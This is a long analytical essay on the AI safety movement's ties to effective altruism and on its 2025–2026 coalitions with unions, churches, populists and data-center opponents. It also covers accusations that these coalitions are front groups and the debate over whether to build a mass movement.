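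Opponents treated the announcement as a confession, so it did not take this argument away from them. Katha Pollitt, a columnist at The Nation who supports abortion rights, complained that it had helped them. But opponents may not have been the intended audience. The change made more sense as a message to staff and patients, because hundreds of current and former employees had recently accused the affiliate's chief executive of racism and abusive management, and she had left a few weeks earlier. The affiliate seems to have lost few organizers over it, and the national federation criticized Sanger in similar terms the following year.

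An organization has good reason to tell the truth about its founder, whether or not anybody rewards it. But criticizing a dead founder does little to reduce stigma, because it gives opponents something to quote and does not change who runs the organization or what it does.

### AI safety's two awkward groups

In most of these studies the radicals and the moderates are separate organizations, but AI safety's founding constituency is harder to separate from its moderates. Effective altruism supplied much of the money and staff for the moderate work on testing and standards. It also supplied many of the people who say that AI could kill everyone, the claim outsiders find most extreme. *Strength in Weakness*, a paper on radical flanks, argues that weak flanks help by making the center look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and confuse its message. Effective altruism is a strong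 flank, since it pays many of the moderates' salaries.

EA, however, is radical in its ideas but quite conventional in its methods, such as research papers, fellowships and meetings with officials. Other groups use confrontational methods, and they are small and poor. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes 2025 hunger strikes in the Bay Area, Britain and India, and a lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco offices after a senior member of the group Stop AI allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, both condemned violence. The writer Anton Leicht worries that a popular strategy risks associating serious organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters."

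An organization can fairly easily distance itself from a protest group if the two share no staff or money. Distancing itself from EA is much harder, and organizations have so far tried to do it in several ways.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its leaders presented the new name mainly as a sign that they wanted to work with many donors rather than only with Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They did not claim to have left EA, so continued ties to it would not contradict what they said. Critics in 2026 still called the organization EA's biggest funder, so the new name has not hidden the connection.

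Anthropic's leaders have gone further. In a 2025 interview with Wired, Daniela Amodei said she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Everything she told Wired may be true, and someone can have these ties without calling themselves an effective altruist, but a reader who discovers them after the interview is still likely to feel misled.

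The press also simplifies careful statements. eNCA accurately described Dario Amodei's distance from the movement in its article, but wrote in the photo caption that he "now denies any link," which is indefensible.

Some effective altruists think their colleagues have gone too far in distancing themselves from EA. *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that AI safety organizations need not advertise where their ideas came from, because labels bring unwanted associations and make alliances harder. But it objects to disparaging EA. It argues that smart people will connect the two anyway, so an organization that disparages EA also disparages its own reasons for caring about extinction. The essay describes a lightly fictionalized retreat of a renamed local group, where most of the 25 people reacted to the idea of earning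 money to donate much as outsiders would. The new name had presumably helped to bring them in, but they did not share the founders' concerns.

### John Sherman and the attack on Altman's home

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, hired John Sherman to reach people AI safety usually doesn't. Sherman had spent decades in television and video production in Baltimore and knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of a podcast on which he called burning down the AI companies' labs the "proper reaction" to their race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Sherman expressed regret and said he had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

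This disavowal was believable because the center quickly gave up an employee. It also lost one of the few people in the field with experience of talking to ordinary television audiences. The center could have avoided having to disavow him by listening to the podcast before hiring him.

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years.

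PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for." Its rules gave that statement some support, since they already barred members from all illegal activity, including peaceful civil disobedience. Anyone can join a public chat server, and posting 34 messages there does not make someone an organizer. Still, a group that recruits in public will sometimes attract people it would never have chosen, and it can't truthfully say that it had nothing to do with them.

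Condemning violence also doesn't answer the argument that the risk of extinction justifies it. A critic might say that if AI will kill everyone, burning down a laboratory looks like the lesser evil, and people who condemn it either don't believe their own warnings or don't mean the condemnation. A good reply is that attacking one executive would not stop development at a dozen companies in several countries, and that a halt needs laws and treaties, which governments are less likely to negotiate with a movement they associate with firebombs. Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have not led to much violence against oil executives. That is reassuring, though few climate campaigners have told the public that everyone will die soon. Groups that warn of extinction would do well to make the argument against violence regularly, since after an attack it sounds like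 damage control.

People who work on AI safety quickly condemned the attack, but outside the field, many Instagram and Reddit users cheered it, some under their full names. If that mood spreads, the most radical people around AI safety may be those who are angry about billionaires and have never heard of EA.

### When a denial fails

Denying ties fails when a reporter can find evidence that contradicts the denial. Money is the easiest thing to check, because large grantmakers publish their grants. An organization that calls itself independent of EA while Coefficient Giving pays most of its budget gives reporters a reason to check. Staff ties are almost as easy to trace, through old conference programs and public profiles. Past statements stay on record longest, as both Sherman and Anthropic's leaders found. Once one denial is shown to be false, people have less reason to believe the next,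 even if it is true, and a coalition with an undisclosed funder will struggle to answer the charge that it is a front.

A narrower statement holds up much better when people check it. An organization can say who funds it, what share of the budget that is, whether the funder has any say over its positions, and where the two have disagreed. The organization then admits the association and disputes only the conclusions people draw from it. This would not satisfy the officials who attacked EA in September 2026, but neither would a denial. It might well satisfy a pastor or a union official who is deciding whether to share a platform and mainly wants to avoid an unpleasant surprise later.

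A break on the scale of the CIO's would also be credible. To make one, AI safety organizations would have to refuse Coefficient's money and part with staff who came through EA. The CIO could lose a fifth of its members and still have several million. AI safety has few other large funders, and it would expel a much larger share of the people who know how to do the work, because many of its most experienced researchers and policy staff came through EA.

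## AI safety's new allies in 2025 and 2026

The AI safety movement can't easily part with its founders, but enough newcomers could make them a minority. Since 2025, a surprising mix of people have begun to campaign on AI, including parents, pastors, unions, actors, admirers of Bernie Sanders and of Steve Bannon, and residents who don't want a data center next door. Few of them joined because they worry about human extinction, so it matters a lot what they and the people who do worry about it can agree on.

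### What each group wants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk, has probably recruited more of these groups than anyone else. In January 2026 it brought political and civic leaders to a hotel in New Orleans to write a set of principles. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced the result that March. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. They want quite different things:

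- Parents' groups such as Parents RISE! want companies to stop chatbots from harming children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have undone the child protections her legislature had just passed. Parents and AI safety researchers can both support testing before release and liability afterward. But a model can be perfectly safe for teenagers and still help somebody build a biological weapon.
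- Many religious critics object to the whole project of building something to surpass human beings. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page, cites Pope Leo's first encyclical, which warned about AI. A researcher who fears losing control of superintelligence might accept it once somebody had shown it to be safe, while some of these critics never would.
- Unions want to protect jobs and have a say in how employers use AI. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped draft the declaration. She told The Verge that FLI and her union had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it."
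- Artists want consent and payment when a company copies their work, voice or face. The overlap is smallest here, since a company could pay every actor in Hollywood and still build a dangerous system.
- Populists on the left and right object to the power of a few billionaires. Sanders visited Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares in Berkeley in February 2026, according to Transformer.
- Opponents of data centers worry about electricity bills, water and noise. Office of Senator Kristen Gonzalez's *The NY Fights AI Data Centers Tour* counts more than 30 large proposals in New York State, which would need nearly twice as much power as all the state's households. Her bill covers public participation, renewable energy, labor standards and electricity rates.

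These organizations have many members, but few people have attended events about AI risk itself. In March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for a protest called Stop the AI Race. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple hundred, mostly men and nearly all white. One of the protesters' demands was that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does, which is sensible but hard to turn into a slogan.

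### One sentence about superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that can outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in." More than 800 people signed before the launch, and well over 100,000 later added their names.

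The early signers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Vatican's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

The wording made this possible, because somebody who wants superintelligence in 20 years and somebody who never wants it can both support a ban with conditions for lifting it. The condition about scientists appeals to people who worry about control, and the one about the public appeals to people who mainly resent not being asked. But the statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, how to recognize a forbidden project, or who would decide that scientists agreed. FLI had been more precise in its March 2023 open letter, when it asked laboratories to stop training systems more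 powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did.

FLI organized the statement, and the signers only had to decide whether to sign it. They formed no joint organization, so Bannon and Rice did not have to meet or agree on anything else. FLI's money comes largely from a 2021 cryptocurrency gift, which FLI valued at about $665 million, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Buterin has also supported effective altruist causes, but the common claim that Dustin Moskovitz funds all AI safety work does not fit FLI.

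### Humans First

Humans First tried to bring activists of the left and right into a single organization. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the group to talks in the summer of 2025 between Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* show, and the heads of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Allen doubts that AI will kill everyone but thought the warnings were compelling enough to start a movement. Two CAIS staff members, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in January 2026.

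Alexander McCoy, who had organized events for Kamala Harris, led its left coalition, and Amy Kremer led its right one. Kremer was an early Tea Party leader who helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The group's first campaign asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies. According to Spitfire News, the group held nine town halls in under a month, starting with four Florida cities in the first week, and Allen promoted the tour on *War Room*. About 75 people, including engineers from AI companies and neighbors worried about the price of electricity, came to a church in Manhattan that March, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

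A month later the two sides split. Humans First became a conservative organization chaired by Kremer, and the left coalition began to form a separate group. "In theory, it was a great idea," Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), but she thought the two sides' language and ways of working were too different. Transformer reports that attacks from conservatives also seem to have contributed significantly to the split. Allen left over the split, and McCoy left too.

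The conservative version did produce a demand close to what AI safety groups want. In May more than 60 Trump allies signed its letter asking the president to require approval of potentially dangerous AI systems before companies deploy them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the letter's complaint about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Trump's officials could not easily dismiss Bannon as a Bay Area progressive.

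Since then Humans First has concentrated on data centers. In *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*, Parks (2026) describes a bus tour with the message that residents are subsidizing wealthy corporations. In *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, Talcott (2026) expected the tour to cause trouble for Republican candidates in close races. KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City* reports that participants at this Utah stop stressed public involvement in planning, and that Kylie Kremer of Humans First posed with a cardboard cutout of the investor behind a local project.

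The group's national leaders have less control over local events than their critics think. More than 30 people protested with Humans First at a planned data center in New Jersey that summer. They included Democrats and Republicans, and those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, learned about Kremer's part in January 6 from a journalist on the day of the protest. Some progressives had already written to her with concerns about the group's politics.

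### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition on September 15. The coalition is an alliance of institutions from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building, including the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital, AI Safety Asia and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Going by that description, it is a more professional group than the pastors and unions who endorsed the March declaration. FLI was involved in both, but they are separate projects.

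The Pro-Human AI Coalition lists five co-founders. Tomicah Tillemann and Lara Galinsky run it; the others are Frank McCourt, the billionaire founder of Project Liberty; Anthony Aguirre of FLI; and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact. The steering committee consists of those three organizations, the Omidyar Network (the philanthropy of eBay's founder) and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The coalition's work includes policy, messaging, designing AI systems, and cooperating with countries other than the United States and China.

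| | Superintelligence statement | Humans First | Pro-Human AI Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | FLI | Two CAIS staff members, working with Allen | Tillemann, Galinsky, McCourt, Aguirre and Henderson |
| Known money | FLI's own funds, largely from Buterin | A loan from CAIS; other funders unclear | Shares unclear, though wealthy philanthropies help steer it |
| Who decides | FLI organized it; others could sign or not | Kremer chairs it; local groups run their own protests | A steering committee of five organizations; members' voting rights unclear |
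| Common demand | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Approval before release of dangerous models; a public voice on data centers | AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair" |

The coalition's demand is the vaguest of the three. Hardly anyone favors unfair AI, so a member can join without giving anything up. A vague demand may be fine for an organization that mostly coordinates other people's work, but it gives legislators no particular reason to vote for any bill. It also makes the steering committee more important, because the committee has to decide which bill counts as "safe."

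### A shared demand and a shared opponent

A coalition united only by an opponent can be larger than one united by a demand, because its members don't have to agree on what they want. In *Everybody Hates Data Centers*, Messersmith-Glavin (2026) found anarchists, union activists, Indigenous organizers and disgruntled Trump supporters on the same side, though they would never have agreed on a joint statement of demands. People who share a demand know when they have won, even if they dislike each other. Without one, the opponent can satisfy some members of the coalition separately. If a company pays for its own power plant and recycles its cooling water, many residents will stop opposing the data center, even though the AI inside will be just as dangerous as before.

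The data center votes of November 3, 2026 show how large this second kind of alliance has become. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opposition had been growing for months in both Republican and Democratic areas, as Engelfried's *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026) described in June.

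These votes don't measure support for AI safety. The measures restricted construction, and opponents of data centers talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which could sway even someone who uses a chatbot all day. A voter who fears extinction from AI could also support a data center because the town needs the tax revenue. The places that voted aren't a random sample of the country, since measures usually reach the ballot where there is already a local fight.

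Blocking data centers slows AI companies to some extent, whatever their opponents' motives, because the companies need computing power. But a developer who loses in one county can try the next one, or another country, where American regulators would find it harder to inspect what the company is training. The companies would also still have no duty to test anything.

These voters could still become allies. Humans First could test this by checking whether people who came out against a data center later support a rule on dangerous models. It is well placed to do so because it has campaigned on both issues. It could ask people at its events about the May letter's demand, then ask them again six months later.

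### The charge that the new groups are fronts

A front group hides who funds it or who makes its decisions. Most smokers' rights groups of the 1980s and 1990s were front groups, so the suspicion is reasonable in principle. David Sacks made a broad version of the charge in Fortune (2025), saying that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. An Ipsos poll from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, had found almost the same gap, 78% to 35%. American opinion had, if anything, improved slightly over the period when the money was supposed to have worsened it.

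The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, made the charge against Humans First in particular, calling it a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised for conservatives. Sacks shared the article while the Manhattan meeting, which drew 75 people to a church, was still going on. His post got more than 21 million views.

Schachtel was right about the origins of Humans First, which CAIS staff incorporated. He was also roughly right about CAIS's funding. He put Coefficient Giving's grants to CAIS at more than $12 million, while Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, reports more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. CAIS then lent Humans First money, which the group had not repaid as of the summer. Kremer declined to say how large the loan was.

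The replies were of mixed quality:

- Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer for Humans First, told NBC News in March that CAIS had incubated the group and given it a loan, to be repaid from donations. This was the best reply, because it confirmed the checkable part of the charge.
- CAIS wrote on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better." That is an awkward thing to say after accepting more than $10 million from effective altruism's largest funder.
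- Allen said, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." His record supports him, since he was attacking transhumanism before Humans First existed and left when he disliked its direction.
- Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years, that Humans First had been spun out by the time she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him." The last part may be literally true, but a loan from an organization he had funded is close enough that she should have mentioned it. The second part is doubtful, because CAIS members had asked around for someone to lead the conservative half, and a former Tea Party organizer recommended her.

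The accusers have their own interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist who later started an AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that, before the 2026 midterms, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. That total includes money from Anthropic, which wants more regulation than most of the others. The loan to Humans First is presumably tiny by comparison, though the accusation could still be true.

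### Checking the Stanford Review

The most detailed accusation appeared on October 29, 2026 in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The main evidence concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organize it. Wang tried to connect both to effective altruist money, with uneven results:

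- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund. But that fund collapsed in November 2022, and by Wang's own dates Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025. Nothing here shows FTX money reaching Guidelight.
- Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, whose transparency page says that Coefficient provides most of its funding. This is a real tie to the effective altruist world, and Hedley's talk at an EA conference in 2016 is another. Both are personal ties, and neither shows who pays Guidelight.
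- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, once worked for an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom Wang calls a "fellow effective altruist." Crawford is a leading figure in progress studies, which wants faster technological growth, and has written on the Effective Altruism Forum about where the two communities disagree.
- Adler gave money to a super PAC that gets most of its funds from Public First, which Wang says is "primarily funded by Anthropic." This money went from Adler to the PAC, so it can't show that anyone was funding Adler. The description of Public First also looks wrong. Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million, while Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) implies that this was about a quarter of the total by the end of June.
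- Encode lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. This is Wang's strongest link, because the money actually went to the group in question. The fund mostly gives away the fortune of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and FLI, who also led Anthropic's first large investment round.
- Wang writes that the sponsors of two AI bills had accepted donations from Anthropic, citing the website OpenSecrets. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, and the site's totals for a company combine gifts from its employees and its political action committee.

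The article therefore shows that people with effective altruist ties helped organize the letter, but not that effective altruists paid for a secret campaign. Most of its funding claims come from pages the organizations had published themselves. Two small nonprofits also could not have made 1,300 people sign a letter asking the government to slow down their own industry.

Guilt by association is easy to apply to anyone. It would be just as unfair to call the article a product of the Trump administration because Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review and Sacks once edited it.

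Wang's weakest claim, about Public First, still raises a real problem. The group does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the other $60 million came from Anthropic's employees or investors. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a personal gift from Dario Amodei that July. The next day, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the group's campaign to win over Republicans. Conservatives who already suspect that somebody is buying their movement will want to know who funded the campaign.

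Money from AI companies may matter even more to critics who want to stop AI altogether. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should lead instead. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) attacks the same connection from the right. A group could satisfy people who dislike Moskovitz's philanthropy and still lose these critics if Anthropic's shareholders funded it.

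### Disclosure and independent control

A skeptical pastor or union official would need to know who funds a group and who can overrule its leaders. Disclosure laws reveal only some of the funding, and with a delay. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that does not disclose its own donors. American charities file annual tax returns that list the grants they made, but a group founded in January 2026 would not normally file its first return until 2027.

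Humans First could answer most of the funding question now by publishing its loan agreement. Readers would want to know the amount, the repayment date, any conditions, and what happens if the group can't repay. A lender that can demand repayment at any time has influence even if it never does. For later donations, the group could name everyone who gives more than a certain amount and say where any intermediary got the money.

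Humans in Control, a different group with a similar name, has been more open about its origins. It announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that Vael Gates had founded it in January 2026, that Jon Warnow had taken over in August, and that it wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. A hostile reporter could quote the post but would have little left to expose. But the group also sought donors on the forum, so it would still have to show that those donors don't set its agenda.

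Independent control is harder to prove than funding. Bylaws help, especially the rules on who appoints the board and who can dismiss the chair, but the most convincing evidence would be a decision that the funder opposed. Humans First may already have made one. Within about a month of its public launch, it gave up the nonpartisan structure that CAIS had helped to design, and Kremer then hired staff from Trump's campaigns. A group controlled by CAIS would be unlikely to do this unless CAIS had wanted a purely conservative group all along. Only CAIS and Kremer know whether CAIS objected.

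The Pro-Human AI Coalition has the opposite problem, because its backers are publicly known and sit on its steering committee. Its other members need to know whether they can change a policy position or only leave. A parents' group, for example, should ask before joining whether it could stop the coalition from endorsing a bill that protected AI companies from lawsuits. The activists who wrote to the big environmental groups in 1990 made a similar complaint about accountability, and adding more supporting organizations would not have satisfied them.

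## The case against a broad AI safety movement, and the replies

Some people who want strong rules against catastrophic AI risk think that AI safety should not try to build a mass movement. The writer Anton Leicht made a detailed case for this in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He objects to safety funders and organizations trying to turn public support into a movement, not to the support itself, which he thinks AI safety already has.

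### Leicht's argument

His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People join a movement for a vague idea and a few specific demands, and they judge its progress by those demands. Changing them feels like betrayal and often causes splits.
2. AI safety has to keep changing its demands, because changes in the technology change which policies would help.
3. Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, so leaders can't justify a new demand by pointing to results. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths.
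4. Simpler causes, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of tech companies, would therefore take over. Most recruits would have joined for those reasons anyway.
5. Meanwhile the movement would damage AI safety's two main assets, which are genuine public support and the credibility of its experts.

### How well the premises hold up

Movements change their demands more often than Leicht implies. Tobacco campaigners went from warning labels to smoke-free restaurants to limits on marketing to children. The anti-abortion movement gave up on a constitutional amendment and focused on the Supreme Court instead. Most members stayed because the goal was the same. The nuclear freeze movement fits Leicht's account better, since it lost support in Congress when its leaders moved from demanding a general freeze to trying to cut off funding for particular weapons.

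His own example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different motives, and he argues that nobody could have moved them to another issue, citing the UK Independence Party's weak results after the referendum. But many of those voters followed the party's former leader, Nigel Farage, to his new Brexit Party, which came first in Britain's 2019 European Parliament election. Renamed Reform UK, it campaigned heavily on immigration in the 2024 general election and won about 14% of the vote.

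Leicht's argument about the technology is stronger. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking companies to withdraw ordinary consumer products. A fixed limit on the computing power used in training also becomes outdated, because companies can improve a model after its main training or use more computing power when it runs. A movement can avoid some of these problems by demanding a duty and letting a regulator set the numbers. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to set the pollution limits, so Earth Day marchers didn't need a view on what those limits should be. But a regulator can set useless limits without most members noticing. Some demands also become outdated in a way that no regulator can fix. Leicht points out that if companies kept their most advanced models for internal use, it would look like a victory for a campaign against releasing them but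 could make things worse.

The lack of visible results is a difficulty, but opponents of nuclear weapons faced it too, and the freeze campaign shrank once arms talks seemed to be making progress. An AI safety movement might be more likely to relax too early than to drift from its goal.

The best evidence for a takeover by simpler causes is Humans First, which has mostly turned from dangerous models to data centers.

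On public support, Leicht cites the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove from a bill in 2025. He thinks they removed it because the opposition was plainly genuine, and that the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition if AI safety groups had been organizing conservatives beforehand. David Sacks's attack on Humans First is close to what Leicht predicted. But Sacks was blaming effective altruist money for Americans' dislike of AI before Humans First existed, and Leicht says officials were already watching where safety money went. Avoiding a movement therefore does not prevent the accusation, although building one makes it easier to document.

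The accusation also applies to Leicht's alternative, which is narrow groups that speak for one constituency, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. He argues that a controversy would do less damage to safety organizations if these groups "aren't identifiable as primarily safety-focused." If AI safety donors were funding such groups, they could fairly be called front groups. The Stanford Review has already attacked Encode over its funding.

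The experts may be less credible than Leicht assumes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field that does much of its work outside universities and often skips peer review, which is slow but earns scientists a good deal of public trust. Transformer also describes an earlier survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, whose main complaints about their own community were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular." The administration's attacks of September 2026 followed calls for a slowdown by the heads of AI companies, and no protest set them off. Forlini reports that critics saw the attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Leicht could still reply that an unruly movement would have made the attacks more effective, and nothing that has happened since rules this out.

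### Organized constituencies and side roads

Alex McCoy, who led the left coalition of Humans First, told Transformer that views like Leicht's are typical of AI safety's "anti-politics." He argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized constituencies that turn up will shape the law. AI safety can't match the industry's money, so it needs allies with their own power.

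The moratorium vote supports McCoy, since Leicht credits it mainly to a campaign led by Steve Bannon, while PauseAI played a much smaller part. But the vote shows only that organized constituencies matter. Leicht accepts this, because his narrow groups are organized constituencies too. He and McCoy disagree about whether AI safety should share a program with such constituencies.

McCoy also attributes worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers to one cause, a set of billionaires who answer to nobody. This is a good way to hold a coalition together, but most AI safety researchers would explain the danger differently, because a publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of a superintelligent system. Another problem is that support borrowed from other groups works best for policies that require little sacrifice from them. A union gives up nothing by backing independent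 tests of frontier models, but it might give up a lot by backing a long international halt, and would probably back one only if its members believed in the danger themselves.

John Sherman thinks they can come to believe in it. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he told Transformer. He imagines a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data center is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. He thinks a movement should welcome all of these worries and then explain that the companies are building something they don't know how to control.

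Rethink Priorities (2025) offers some support. In the same survey that asked Americans about effective altruism, about half of the respondents rated several statements about AI. People who agreed that AI poses a significant danger also tended to agree with statements about bias and privacy, even one that played down speculative harms in favor of ethical ones. The public evidently doesn't divide into the rival camps that advocates of the two causes have sometimes formed. But Sherman's argument requires worry about one risk to lead to worry about another, which a correlation can't show. Someone who distrusts technology companies may agree with both kinds of statement without either belief causing the other.

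### What the Seismic survey measured

Both sides can cite research by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to care more about responsible AI. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. But respondents ranked AI very low when they compared it with problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

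"Biosecurity and pandemic prevention" ranked just above AI at the bottom of the list of today's problems. A comment on the forum post *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI* points out that this label combines two different things. Most people were probably thinking about the next Covid, not engineered viruses, so their answers are weak evidence of how they see AI's role in biological weapons.

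Transformer wrote that existential risk is last on the public's list of AI concerns "across every demographic," according to Seismic. The claim seems to come from a separate test in October 2025, described in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The aim was to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition. The test used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each of 1,063 Americans saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least persuasive, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last overall. But it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim about "every demographic" is wrong.

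A bigger problem is that this method produces only a ranking. Respondents had to reject one message in every question, so a message could finish last even if most people found it fairly convincing. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69% of 1,509 Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could do so. The figures in Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) were higher, at 86% for misinformation and 82% for job loss, but 69% is still a large majority. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme.

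Leicht could infer from the ranking that people with other concerns would dominate any large movement. Transformer infers from it that existential risk can't get onto the agenda without a coalition. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement narrowly about AI safety is a bad idea, but they want one about jobs and children. It would demand testing before release, independent audits, liability and transparency, and these rules could later cover catastrophic risks. They concede that this "spillover" could stall at age limits for chatbots or parental controls, which would calm the public without making governments better able to deal with more serious risks.

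The research can't settle this argument, because it measured what appeals to people now, not what they would demand a year after joining. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter, and often felt it was up to them to retrain, which is a problem for a plan that starts with jobs. But Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been using a chatbot. This suggests that Sherman's side road leads at least as far as an interest in regulation.

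Seismic's finding that AI ranks low may also be out of date. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a newer poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Seismic asked about today's problems, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

### Can effective altruists lead the opposition?

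Leicht and his critics disagree about how many people AI safety should organize, while Connor Williams is more concerned with who should lead them. He argues that effective altruism can't be the movement that stops the AI companies because it is too close to them and too open to handing the future over to AI.

The charge of closeness to AI companies is partly about money. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, the critic Émile Torres (2026) predicted that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring effective altruism billions of dollars. Torres exaggerates in calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization." But if early employees donate their shares, part of the movement's income will depend on how well one AI company does, and a ban on superintelligence would probably lower the shares' value. That conflict of interest would make the movement a poor choice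 to lead a campaign for a ban, much as a cancer charity funded by tobacco dividends would be a poor choice to lead a campaign to close the tobacco companies, even if its research were excellent.

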